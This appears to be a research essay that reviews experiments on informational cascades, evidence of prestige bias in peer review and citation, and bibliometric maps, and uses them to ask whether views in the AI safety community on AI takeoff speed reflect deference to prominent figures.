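In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an experiment that turned the model into a game. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns with different mixes of balls, and they then took turns guessing publicly which urn was being used. Cascades formed much as the theory predicted. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested in a new experiment whether people were reasoning by Bayesian updating, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data better.

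Later work supports the idea that people give their own signals too much weight, though less than it first seemed. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough. The third researcher in the takeoff example faces odds of 7:3, so the average participant in that position would only just have joined the cascade.

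Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data instead of using the values the experimenters had set. After correcting this in a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they put the threshold at about 1.6:1. Participants made the better choice 60 percent of the time when they should have followed others, and 92 percent when they should have trusted themselves.

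Stubborn people keep revealing what they know, which might make cascades less of a danger than the model implies. But March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, found that the best-informed participants followed others too readily. They gave some people signals that were right 86 percent of the time and let them watch guesses by others whose signals were right 67 percent of the time. Those guesses never contained enough evidence to outweigh the better signal. Yet once the guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average participant went with the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses. People with weak signals trusted their own signals too much.

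If researchers behave as the participants did, the community will lose its most valuable dissent, which comes from people who know a subject well and find a large majority against them. The experiments don't show whether prestige makes this worse, because the participants were not following anyone they admired. The participants also knew how reliable their signals were, which nobody thinking about AI takeoff knows.

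### Do visible reasons prevent cascades?

Forum users can object that they see one another's reasons as well as their conclusions. Christiano, for example, published his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, and anyone could examine them. This matters because the cascade depends on hidden signals. If each person could see all the earlier signals as well as the choices, contrary evidence would keep accumulating even while everyone followed the majority, and would eventually overturn a wrong consensus. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* contrasts hidden signals with visible ones, which almost surely lead a large group to the right choice.

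The community's habit of stating probabilities also helps prevent cascades. In the example, a second researcher giving a percentage would say 84 percent for slow takeoff if his signal agreed with the first researcher's and 50 percent if it did not, so the third could tell which signal he had seen. A cascade can form only when choices are coarse enough to hide such differences. Taking a job, awarding a grant, and saying that one is in the slow-takeoff camp are all that coarse.

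Still, a forum differs from the case in which everyone sees everything, because most people who agree with a post never write down what they thought of each step. A reader may find one premise weak, assume that so many capable people could not have missed a flaw, and never mention her doubt. People can also count one opinion twice, and March and Ziegelmeyer cite strong experimental evidence that people overlook such repetition and therefore imitate too much.

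They also ran a version of their own experiment in which participants saw other people's signals directly, and those with the best signals still followed the majority too readily. This shows that making evidence visible is not enough if people weigh it badly. It doesn't show that published reasons are useless, because coloured balls are a poor stand-in for arguments, which a reader can check and reject.

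Publishing reasons also does little to make opinions independent. If 59 people read the same argument and all miss the same flaw, they will all be wrong even without a cascade. I expect open argument to prevent the extreme case, where a group stops learning altogether, but not the milder one, where early and prominent opinions count for too much and errors take a long time to correct.

### The marks of a cascade

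The opinion of a community in a cascade should depend on who spoke first, unlike that of a community whose members weighed the same evidence. Testing this properly takes several groups that start with the same information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes such an experiment with music, in which separate groups of listeners could see what others in their own group had downloaded, and the song rankings differed greatly from group to group. The AI safety community has only one history, so it can't be tested this way. A resemblance between its opinion and an early speaker's is weak evidence of a cascade, because the person with the best evidence may also have spoken first.

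Opinion in a cascade should also shift easily when a leader changes sides. But leaders often change sides because of new evidence, and their followers may be reacting to it too. The rush to shorter timelines in November 2026 fits both explanations, because METR's findings and the revisions by well-known forecasters came within days of each other. A reversal would be better evidence of a cascade if the leader gave no new reasons and opinion followed anyway.

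When many people agree but few can give their reasons, their agreement is harder to explain by shared evidence, though some may have forgotten arguments they once checked. Being able to give reasons doesn't prove that someone reached a conclusion independently, because a follower can learn the leader's reasons after adopting the conclusion.

Agreement is the least informative sign of deference, since good shared evidence would also produce it. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to ask participants for their beliefs, because people who make the same choice may be ignoring their own signals or may have signals that agree. A survey on takeoff speed could similarly ask researchers for their independent impressions as well as their all-things-considered beliefs. If the impressions differed widely but the beliefs were close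 together, deference would be a much better explanation than shared evidence, which should have brought both closer together.

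## What studies of other sciences found about prestige

Unlike participants in the cascade experiments, working scientists have famous colleagues to follow, and researchers have tried for decades to measure how a famous name affects the reception of a piece of work. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable contributions. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who already have much receive more. The effect is hard to test because eminent scientists may also do better work. The most informative studies therefore change the name on the same work, or use an accident that changed who saw the name without changing the work.

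### One paper under three names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran such a test on a real submission to a finance journal. Two members of the team had written the paper. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university and had 42. The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some received a version that named only Smith, some a version that named only Inoua, and some a version that named neither. The text was otherwise identical, and the team had kept it off the internet so that reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

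For the main comparison, the invitation itself named nobody, so the name could not influence who agreed to review. This part of the experiment produced 313 reports, with these recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith (laureate) | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

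The odds of a recommendation to reject were about six and a half times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the manuscript higher on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. So the name seems to have affected how strong they found the reasoning as well as how leniently they treated the paper. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person carries over to things one has not yet assessed. They doubt that reviewers were favouring a friend, because few can have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous. They found no sign that reviewers with long records of their own were less affected.

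Other researchers received an invitation to review that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. Among those who replied, 38.5 percent agreed when it named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Smith's lead was statistically significant, but the gap between the other two was not. Reviewers who knew from the invitation that Inoua had written the paper judged it less harshly than those who first saw the name on the manuscript. The people most inclined to dismiss an unknown author's work may decline to review it, which would spare the author some harsh judgements.

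We can't tell from the experiment which reviewers were right about the paper. A reviewer can't check every step, and may reasonably think that a laureate is less likely to have made a hidden mistake. But the editor already knows who wrote the paper and needs the reviewers' judgment of the text. If Smith's name raises their ratings and the editor then gives it weight as well, his reputation counts twice. The same can happen when forum readers see a high score on a famous author's post.

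### Why other experiments found less

*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample and found that affiliation had almost no effect. In the study, 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, including astronomy and public health, each rated an abstract from their own discipline. The abstract was the same for everyone in a discipline, but the affiliation shown was a high-status US university, a lower-status US university or a lower-status university elsewhere. On a scale from 4 to 20, any average effect of the affiliation was probably smaller than 0.3 points. Two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in one of them political scientists preferred the abstract from the lower-status university.

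Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment comparing single-blind and double-blind review at a prestigious computer science conference. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows. According to Nielsen and colleagues, each of 500 submissions went to two single-blind and two double-blind reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that seeing names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors, and by nearly as much for papers from top universities.

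A laureate's name may impress people more than a university's does. A famous university employs thousands of researchers, so its name is weak evidence about any one of them. This probably explains part of the difference between the finance experiment and the survey of abstracts, but it can't explain all of it, because universities did matter at the computer science conference.

The stakes also differed: the conference reviewers were helping to decide which papers to accept, while the scientists who rated abstracts were answering a survey. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that status might matter more in real reviewing. They add that their participants had to read the abstract, whereas a scientist ordinarily might skip an abstract after seeing a modest affiliation.

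The finance paper may have been unusually divisive. With no name on it, about half the reviewers wanted to reject it and almost a quarter wanted to accept it with minor changes at most. A name can more easily sway a reviewer who is unsure about a paper than one who finds it clearly excellent or clearly bad. Since Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, we can't tell how much their result depends on how divisive that paper was.

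Some disagreement also comes from how researchers measure prestige. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* (Frachtenberg and McConville, 2022) compared authors who published at 56 computer systems conferences in 2017. If visible names help famous authors, single-blind conferences should have more of them. Publication counts fit that pattern, since the most prolific author on each paper averaged 272 past publications at single-blind conferences and 231 at double-blind ones. Citations per paper show the opposite, averaging 34 at single-blind conferences and 46 at double-blind ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

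*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles where reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Like other comparisons between conferences, this one can't isolate what reviewers do, because authors choose where to submit and the most competitive conferences tend to be double-blind.

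### Who gets read

People can also choose to read a work because of its author's name, before anyone has judged the work itself. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied scientists who had become investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US research charity. The appointment is a major honour in biomedicine. They compared citations to articles these scientists had published before their appointment with citations to matched articles by scientists who were not appointed. An old article doesn't improve when its author wins an honour, so any extra citations are likely to come from the author's new status.

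After the appointment, articles received about 12 percent more citations than expected, or about six more for an article that would have collected 50 over the period. The increase didn't last long, and it was larger when an article's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent beforehand. A citation shows only that someone chose to mention the article, so the honour may have brought it more readers or made the same readers trust it more.

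Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) studied a case in which authors' names disappeared by accident. Volunteers at the Internet Engineering Task Force write technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and an email announces it to the others. When submissions were unusually numerous, these emails replaced individual authors' names with "et al." This was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one factor as if at random. Drafts rushed out in a busy week may be worse than others, but this should affect well-known and unknown authors alike, so Simcoe and Waguespack tested whether losing the name hurt well-known authors more.

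Drafts by high-status authors were normally published more often, and visible names explained up to three-quarters of that advantage. The names were missing only outside the drafts, which still listed their authors, so leaving them out probably mainly affected which drafts people opened. Names made no difference for a set of drafts that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny. High-status authors' drafts also attracted more online discussion, which may have helped the authors improve them.

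The prestige of the person who recommends a work can matter too. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two people with large followings on X who regularly post links to new machine-learning papers. Half of their posts appeared within a day of the paper's release, before most researchers could have formed an opinion of it. The study matched 6,890 papers that AK had shared, and 955 that Komatsuzaki had shared, with papers they had not. Each pair came from the same conference and year, covered similar topics and had authors of similar standing. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

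The two curators may simply pick better papers. Weissburg and colleagues could compare conference reviewers' scores for 939 of the 7,222 pairs, and the shared papers had not scored significantly higher. A curator might still notice something that review scores don't reflect, such as a topic about to become fashionable. When the team applied a statistical correction for such hidden differences, the estimated effect of sharing shrank but did not disappear. They also mention randomised trials in other fields in which tweeting about articles had no clear effect on citations. The curators in the machine-learning study had far larger audiences, so both findings could be right.

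Famous authors may have a bigger advantage where nobody has vetted the work. In *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, Miura and Sakata (2025) compared citations to journal articles with citations to preprints, which are unreviewed papers like those on arXiv. They matched 17 broad fields of preprints with journals of similar subject, age and average citation count. In every field, citations were more unequal among preprints, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all.

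The tendency of already popular papers to attract more citations was no stronger among preprints than among journal articles. The authors' standing seems to have mattered more. Researchers with highly cited journal articles were cited more than average authors in both places, and their lead was larger in preprints. Miura and Sakata suggest that readers hesitate to cite an unknown author when no journal has checked the work. However, the preprint fields contained far more papers than the journals did. Nobody can read them all, so more would have gone uncited whoever wrote them, and fame may explain less of the inequality than it seems to.

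### Ideas that travel with people

Prestige can also help an idea spread when departments hire people who work on it. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, assembled data on 5,032 faculty members at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They followed five research topics and found 241 cases in which a department took up a topic for the first time. In 88 of these, or 37 percent, the department had hired somebody who already worked on the topic. In the others, someone already on the staff had started working on it. When a new hire brought the topic, they came from a more prestigious university than the one that hired them 81 percent of the time.

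Some of this would happen by chance, so the team randomly shuffled paper titles among the faculty for comparison. For four topics, hiring accounted for significantly more of the spread in the real data than in the shuffled data. It accounted for 48 percent of the spread of mechanism design, a branch of economics that computer scientists also study, compared with 21 percent in the shuffled data. Deep learning was the exception, at 35 and 34 percent, because it was so popular that departments took it up whether or not they hired anyone who knew it.

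Morgan and colleagues then simulated how an idea might spread along these hiring links, each of which joins the department where a person trained to the one where they work. An idea had a fixed chance of crossing each link, and a higher chance represented a better idea. Good ideas spread widely from most starting points, but weaker ones did so only if they began at a prestigious department. Eighteen of the 205 departments had trained half of all the faculty, so an idea that began at one of them had many more links to spread along.

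Nobody in the simulation favors an idea because of where it came from, so the advantage of prestigious departments comes entirely from their position in the network. Prestige could therefore shape a field's opinions even if its members never deferred to anyone. The simulation shows that this is possible, but not how much it happens in practice. It assumes that ideas travel mainly along hiring links, though letting some ideas jump randomly between departments reduced the advantage only slightly.

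### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because they come to accept it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The team grouped articles by similarity of subject matter to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of comparable scientists who were still alive, and checked whether publication rates diverged after the deaths. Comparing the two sets removes any trend that affected both.

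After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the star's subfield and other scientists published more. In a working-paper version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the non-collaborators' increase at 8.6 percent on average. To their surprise, most of the increase came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

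There was little sign that the stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. Fewer than 1 percent of them sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of such research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary itself deterred outsiders. Most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Outsiders were slower to arrive where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding or journals.

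The study is good evidence that eminent people affect which research gets done, but it doesn't show that anyone had deferred to their opinions, because Azoulay and colleagues counted articles and grants rather than measuring beliefs. The outsiders may have already disagreed with the star but been unwilling to say so, or they may have had no view on the subject until there was room for them in the field. The star's former collaborators may have kept their opinions and published less because they had lost a partner. In each case, the literature would change direction without anyone changing their mind, which would be a composition effect.

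Planck's remark could therefore be right about what a field publishes but wrong about what its members believe. Azoulay and colleagues note that tests of whether established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do have found little support for the idea.

Senior scientists may also influence the direction of their own teams' work. In *The golden cage of science*, Zhang, Bi and Zhou (2026) analysed 5.3 million articles from eight disciplines. They compared the standing of the first author, who usually does most of the research, with that of the last author, who usually supervises it. Articles whose first and last authors had similar standing received a median of about 10 citations. When the last author's standing was much higher, the median was as high as 38.

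But these articles were less disruptive. An article counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as if it were a new starting point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that junior researchers who depend on a senior colleague for resources follow that colleague's agenda. Their data can't confirm this, because the same pattern could appear if eminent scientists chose projects that extend established research and recruited juniors to carry them out.

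### Isolating the effect of seeing a paper

Most studies of citations can't show whether prestige brought in more readers or made the same readers more favourable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, measured the effect of merely seeing that a paper exists. They used records of 551,000 invitations to review manuscripts for a medical journal between 2012 and 2022. Each email showed the title, the abstract and the authors' names. People who agreed to review were already citing the author much more often than the rest, which would have skewed any comparison that included them. The team therefore compared two groups who did no reviewing: 247,000 people who clicked a link to decline, and so had probably looked at the email, and 204,000 who never responded.

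Before the invitation, people who later clicked and people who did not respond cited the author at almost the same rate. Afterwards, those who clicked cited the author about 14 percent more, and after five years the gap was 29 percent. The absolute effect was tiny, roughly one extra citation a year for every 480 people.

People who bother to decline may also follow the literature more closely than people who ignore the email. To get around this, Wang and colleagues used the day on which the invitation went out. About 10 percent of invitations went out at weekends, when scientists pay less attention to email. The day should have nothing to do with how good the manuscript is or how much the recipient cares about its subject, so it works like a lottery that decides who sees the invitation. The effect of seeing it is then:

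effect of seeing = difference in later citations / difference in the share who saw it

Suppose 60 percent of people look at a weekday invitation and 50 percent look at a weekend one. If those invited on weekdays go on to cite the author 0.002 more times per year on average, the difference must come from the 10 percent who looked only because of the day. For them, seeing the invitation raised citations by an average of 0.002/0.1, or 0.02 a year. Economists call the day of the week an instrument. The calculation is valid only if the day affects later citations solely through whether people look at the invitation. It would fail if, for example, editors saved their most interesting manuscripts for weekdays.

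With the real data, this method gave an effect of 0.029 citations a year, about 14 times the estimate from comparing people who clicked with people who did not. Wang and colleagues believe the simpler comparison was too conservative. A gap that large is a reason for caution, and so is an inconsistency in the results. The explanation depends on weekend invitations getting less attention, but the supplementary tables show that people who did not review were more likely to have clicked "decline" after a weekend invitation. The study is therefore more useful as a model for designing other studies than as a measurement of the effect.

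It separates exposure from quality, because the same kinds of manuscript go to the same kinds of people and who notices them depends on chance. It does not separate the effect of the name from that of the content, because the email showed both. A recipient who later cited the author may have remembered an interesting abstract or an important person. Separating the two would require a second lottery to decide which emails included the names, much as Huber and colleagues varied the name in their invitations.

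### What carries over to a small field that argues on forums

A forum post is more like an internet draft or a preprint than a journal article, because it carries its author's name and no reviewer has checked it. Authors' names affected how internet drafts fared until the drafts received closer scrutiny, and the Howard Hughes appointment helped most when an article's quality was uncertain. Quality is especially uncertain in posts about takeoff speed, so an author's name should matter more for them than for posts that report tests on an existing AI model, which other researchers can rerun.

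The finance experiment also makes it seem less likely that publishing one's reasons is enough to prevent readers from relying on prestige. Its reviewers had the whole paper and had agreed to evaluate it, yet the author's name still made a large difference. Forums do have an advantage over confidential review, because every later reader can see the flaws that commenters point out. But if forum comments follow the same pattern as discussion of internet drafts, well-known authors will get most of this criticism. Their mistakes would then be found sooner than other people's, and good posts by unknown authors would get less help.

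Personal ties are harder to rule out in a small community. Few of the finance reviewers can have known Smith, and he never learned who they were. Many people in AI safety have worked with the field's leading figures or applied to them for money, or hope to, and they comment in public. If they respond more warmly to a famous name, it could be out of friendship or caution as well as admiration. But people who know an author also have a better idea of how reliable that author is, so the name may give them more information than it gives a stranger.

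The study of deaths is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and their estimate is an average over hundreds of stars, whereas AI safety has had only a handful. Outsiders also need no laboratory or grant to write a forum post. Yudkowsky's fame drew many people into the field. It may also have put off researchers who saw the problem differently, but people who never joined are difficult to count.

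Hiring probably matters more in AI safety than in computer science. If a few organisations train or employ most newcomers, those organisations' views on takeoff will spread as the newcomers move to other jobs, just as ideas from 18 departments had a head start in the simulation. The field's average opinion could then shift a great deal because its membership changed, even if nobody changed their mind.

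None of these studies measured how probable people thought a claim was before and after they saw a name on it. The study of finance reviewers came closest because the reviewers rated whether the data supported the conclusions, but someone can rate an argument highly and still think its conclusion is unlikely. The evidence about attention is also compatible with readers judging what they read on its merits, as readers of Christiano's 2018 post on takeoff may have done.

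## What citation analysis can and cannot show

Nobody recorded what readers of Christiano's 2018 post believed before they read it. The remaining evidence is the links, references and joint papers that people in AI safety produced. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of such records, is inexpensive and can cover years when nobody was running surveys. But most of its measures would look much the same whether a view spread because of its argument or because of its author's prestige.

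### Counting and mapping references

A citation count is the number of later works that refer to a given one. Suppose an unknown writer states an argument for slow takeoff in 2015 and a famous one repeats it in 2018. If the argument itself persuades people, citations should start to build up soon after 2015, and some should still go to the unknown writer after 2018. If the famous name persuades them, there should be few citations before 2018, and nearly all the later ones should go to the famous writer's version. But the second pattern would also appear if the writer's fame had only brought the argument more readers.

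Two works are co-cited when a third cites both. Analysts link works that are often cited together, and the links form clusters. *pyBiblioNet* (2026), a paper on software for such analyses, recommends using these clusters to find related works and new research areas. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), for example, three much-cited articles are in the middle of the co-citation map and connect its clusters. People who had weighed an argument about AI takeoff would tend to cite it with objections to it, while admirers of its author might cite it with the author's work on other subjects. But admirers can also cite objections in order to dismiss them.

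A co-authorship network links people who have written a paper together. If personal influence matters most, a view should spread from a leader to her collaborators and then to theirs, whereas a persuasive argument should spread to strangers about as easily. But a view could also appear to spread through collaborators because they hear the argument in more detail than strangers do, or because people often choose to work with those who already agree with them.

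Centrality measures how well placed someone is in a network. The simplest version counts a person's links. Betweenness centrality instead looks at the shortest chain of links between every two other people:

betweenness of a person = sum, over all pairs of other people, of the share of their shortest chains that run through that person

Suppose three theorists have all written papers with one another, and three experimenters have done the same. Ana has written with all six, and no one else has written with members of both groups. The shortest chain of coauthors between any theorist and any experimenter therefore runs through her. There are nine such pairs, so her betweenness is 9, while everyone else's is 0. If prestige drives opinion, the views of central people should spread further than equally good arguments from the margins. But they might do so anyway, because central people have more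 routes for passing on ideas, as in the simulation of computer science departments, and no network shows which arguments were equally good.

### What authors say their citations meant

A more direct approach is to ask people why they cited something. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015 across 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics. About 15 percent of those they emailed completed the survey, for a total of 9,380 respondents and 17,154 citations. For each citation, respondents rated on a five-level scale how much the cited work had influenced the research choices in their own paper.

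According to the answers, 54 percent of citations, excluding self-citations, had minor or very minor influence on the citing paper, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. Only 17.6 percent had major influence, meaning that the cited work shaped a core part of the paper or motivated the whole project.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that, on average, citations to highly cited works were more likely to mark major influence than citations to less-cited ones. The estimated chance was 6.2 percent for a work with one citation, 15.6 percent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 percent for one with 10,000. Respondents had found the highly cited works earlier in their projects and more often through colleagues or talks, and they knew the contents better. These results run against the expectation that famous works attract the emptiest citations because everyone recognises them and they lend authority.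 The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, for example, argued that people who cited her classic paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the idea. Even in Teplitskiy and colleagues' estimates, about four in five citations to the most famous works did not mark major influence.

Famous works may be better, so the researchers tested whether fame itself affected ratings by showing a random 15 percent of respondents how often each work had been cited and how it ranked in its field. Seeing this information lowered ratings of overall quality, novelty, significance and generalizability by 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, or about three to five points on a 100-point scale, for works in the less-cited half. It made no substantial difference to ratings of works in the more-cited half. The effect may be larger in ordinary reading, because these respondents had already cited the works and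 many probably knew how famous they were.

The effect on perceived validity was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Validity is the rating closest to whether an argument holds up, so the experiment is better evidence that obscurity makes work seem unimportant than that it makes it seem wrong. In the finance experiment, the laureate's name did change how well reviewers thought the data supported the conclusions. A famous author may affect such judgements more than a high citation count does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

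The experiment also measured only perceptions. Respondents who thought highly of a work had read it more closely, but Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that real differences in quality explain most of this correlation.

For AI safety, the survey implies that a citation is weak evidence of persuasion. It may be even weaker than the 54 percent suggests, because the question was about research choices, not beliefs. A researcher could build a paper on Christiano's definition of slow takeoff and still expect a fast one. The survey also implies that careful discussion of a work doesn't rule out the influence of prestige. If people read famous work more closely, a well-known author's post will get thoughtful replies partly because of who wrote it, while an equally good post by an unknown author may get only a passing mention.

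A citation also does not show whether someone formed a belief before or after reading the cited work. In an earlier version of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), respondents had found 58 percent of their references before the project began or in its early stages. They found the rest during analysis, writing or peer review, and knew those works less well. Someone who already expects a slow takeoff and looks for a respectable source while drafting will produce the same citation as someone whom that source convinced.

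### Maps of AI safety

Researchers have drawn several maps of the field, mostly without using citations. In the 2022 study that counted forum posts and papers, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each text's title and abstract into a list of numbers. An algorithm then grouped the texts by similarity into five clusters, which the team labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The map predates most of the field's recent growth, and the team acknowledged that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

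The clustering did not use authors' names, yet different people dominated different clusters. Stuart Armstrong, for instance, wrote 154 of the pieces on alignment foundations. Yudkowsky was not among the five most prolific authors in any cluster, so a count of publications would have missed the person whose influence the community argues about most. The method also groups texts by subject, not conclusion, so a post defending fast takeoff and a post attacking it would probably end up in the same cluster because they use the same words.

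In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) grouped publications by the citations between them, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. All three are technical subjects about how AI systems behave. Readers cannot use the resulting map to follow a dispute over takeoff speed, because CSET did not look for work on it.

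*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps who works with whom in the two fields. The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant. About 45 percent of these matched only safety keywords, 46 percent matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both. The map links the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

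By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations joined authors from the same side. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The separation is real, but some of the other results are less striking than they appear. Most of the concentration of contact among a few authors comes from the general shape of the network. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller read as a sign that contact depends on a small elite, but the figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels. Also, 51 percent of the linked authors had matched keywords from both fields.

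Roytburg and Miller built their network from co-authorships because they considered citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how people receive ideas. They concede that the network misses influence through reading. For example, two people who have never written together may have learned their views on AI from the same author.

For a smaller project, Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in the social sciences picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. They began with landmark papers, added others through X, the forums and Google Scholar, then checked the result against four reading lists, including LessWrong's annual selections and a Harvard syllabus. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To stop papers with long author lists from dominating, the students gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with n authors a link of strength 1/√(n − 1). The pair on a two-author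 paper gets a link of 1, and each pair on a ten-author paper gets a link of 1/3.

More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than 10 percent had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers, but universities were more central.

The students posted their network on LessWrong and asked what was wrong with it. One reader, josh l, replied that 200 papers was a narrow sample and that the corpus amounted to what a few sources treat as canon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, just one of those papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Another reader said that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from universities, which might make universities look more central than they are. Thieser answered that any hand-picked sample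 reflects opinions, which was why they had asked for feedback. They planned to compare the results with a larger set, Thieser said.

The objection about the canon is especially serious for a study of prestige. If respected people's recommendations decide which papers enter the corpus, prestige has shaped the sample before the analysis begins. The corpus would then lack the papers that nobody recommended, which a researcher would need for comparison.

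The same reader suggested analysing citations as well. The students had considered this but decided against it for this project. They could find no convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and they thought a citation was harder to interpret than a co-authored paper. They were also interested in collaboration, not influence.

Results like these depend heavily on what the analyst counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page uses a broad definition. It lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a US organisation, about 21 percent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, around 280 times as many as the students chose. Someone could be central in one collection and barely appear in the other.

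All these maps record what people wrote about, whom they cited or whom they worked with, but not what they believed about takeoff or why they cited one source over another. Two people who co-wrote an interpretability paper will appear next to each other in the network even if they disagree completely about how abruptly AI will improve.

### Posts, memos and talks

Much of the dispute over takeoff happened outside the literature that these databases cover. CSET drew on six collections of scholarly work, including Web of Science and arXiv, but no forums. Roytburg and Miller left out even preprints, partly to avoid counting a paper twice. A LessWrong post, *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum*, criticizes the lack of easy support for citing the sites' posts in academic papers. An author who learned an argument from a post may therefore cite a later paper instead, which credits whoever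 wrote the argument up formally. Private memos and conversations usually leave no reference.

Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, searched scholarly publications for references to London School of Economics blogs and found that scholars were citing them increasingly often. The same search would find scholarly citations of forum posts, but it would miss citations from one post to another.

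Raemon (2023), in *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, ranked LessWrong posts by "pingbacks", the links they had received from elsewhere on the site. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first for 2022, with 159. Christiano's reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", had 28, although the two posts had almost the same vote score, 870 and 862. Counting links would therefore make Yudkowsky's post look far more influential than Christiano's, while counting votes would make them look about equal. Yudkowsky's post may have received more links just because a numbered list of dangers is convenient to link to, whether the person linking accepts it or wants to refute it.

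The "death with dignity" post had 73 links from other authors, more than many technical posts from that year, though Garfinkel thought it contained no substantial arguments. The count does not distinguish people the post persuaded from people arguing against it. Authors' links to their own work also inflate such counts. One instalment of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI had 37 pingbacks, 28 of them his own.

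A commenter proposed a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many other pages link to. Raemon's preferred ranking already does something similar by adding the vote scores of the linking posts. Such measures are good for finding posts that prominent people discuss, which makes them poor at showing whether prominence caused the discussion.

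### Following one argument

A better analysis would trace a single argument instead of counting references to whole works. One example is the argument that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, competing companies will already be selling slightly worse versions. Researchers could break this argument into premises that a coder would recognise even when they are reworded. The coder could then search posts, papers and transcripts of talks for the argument's first appearance and collect every later mention, including those that cite no source.

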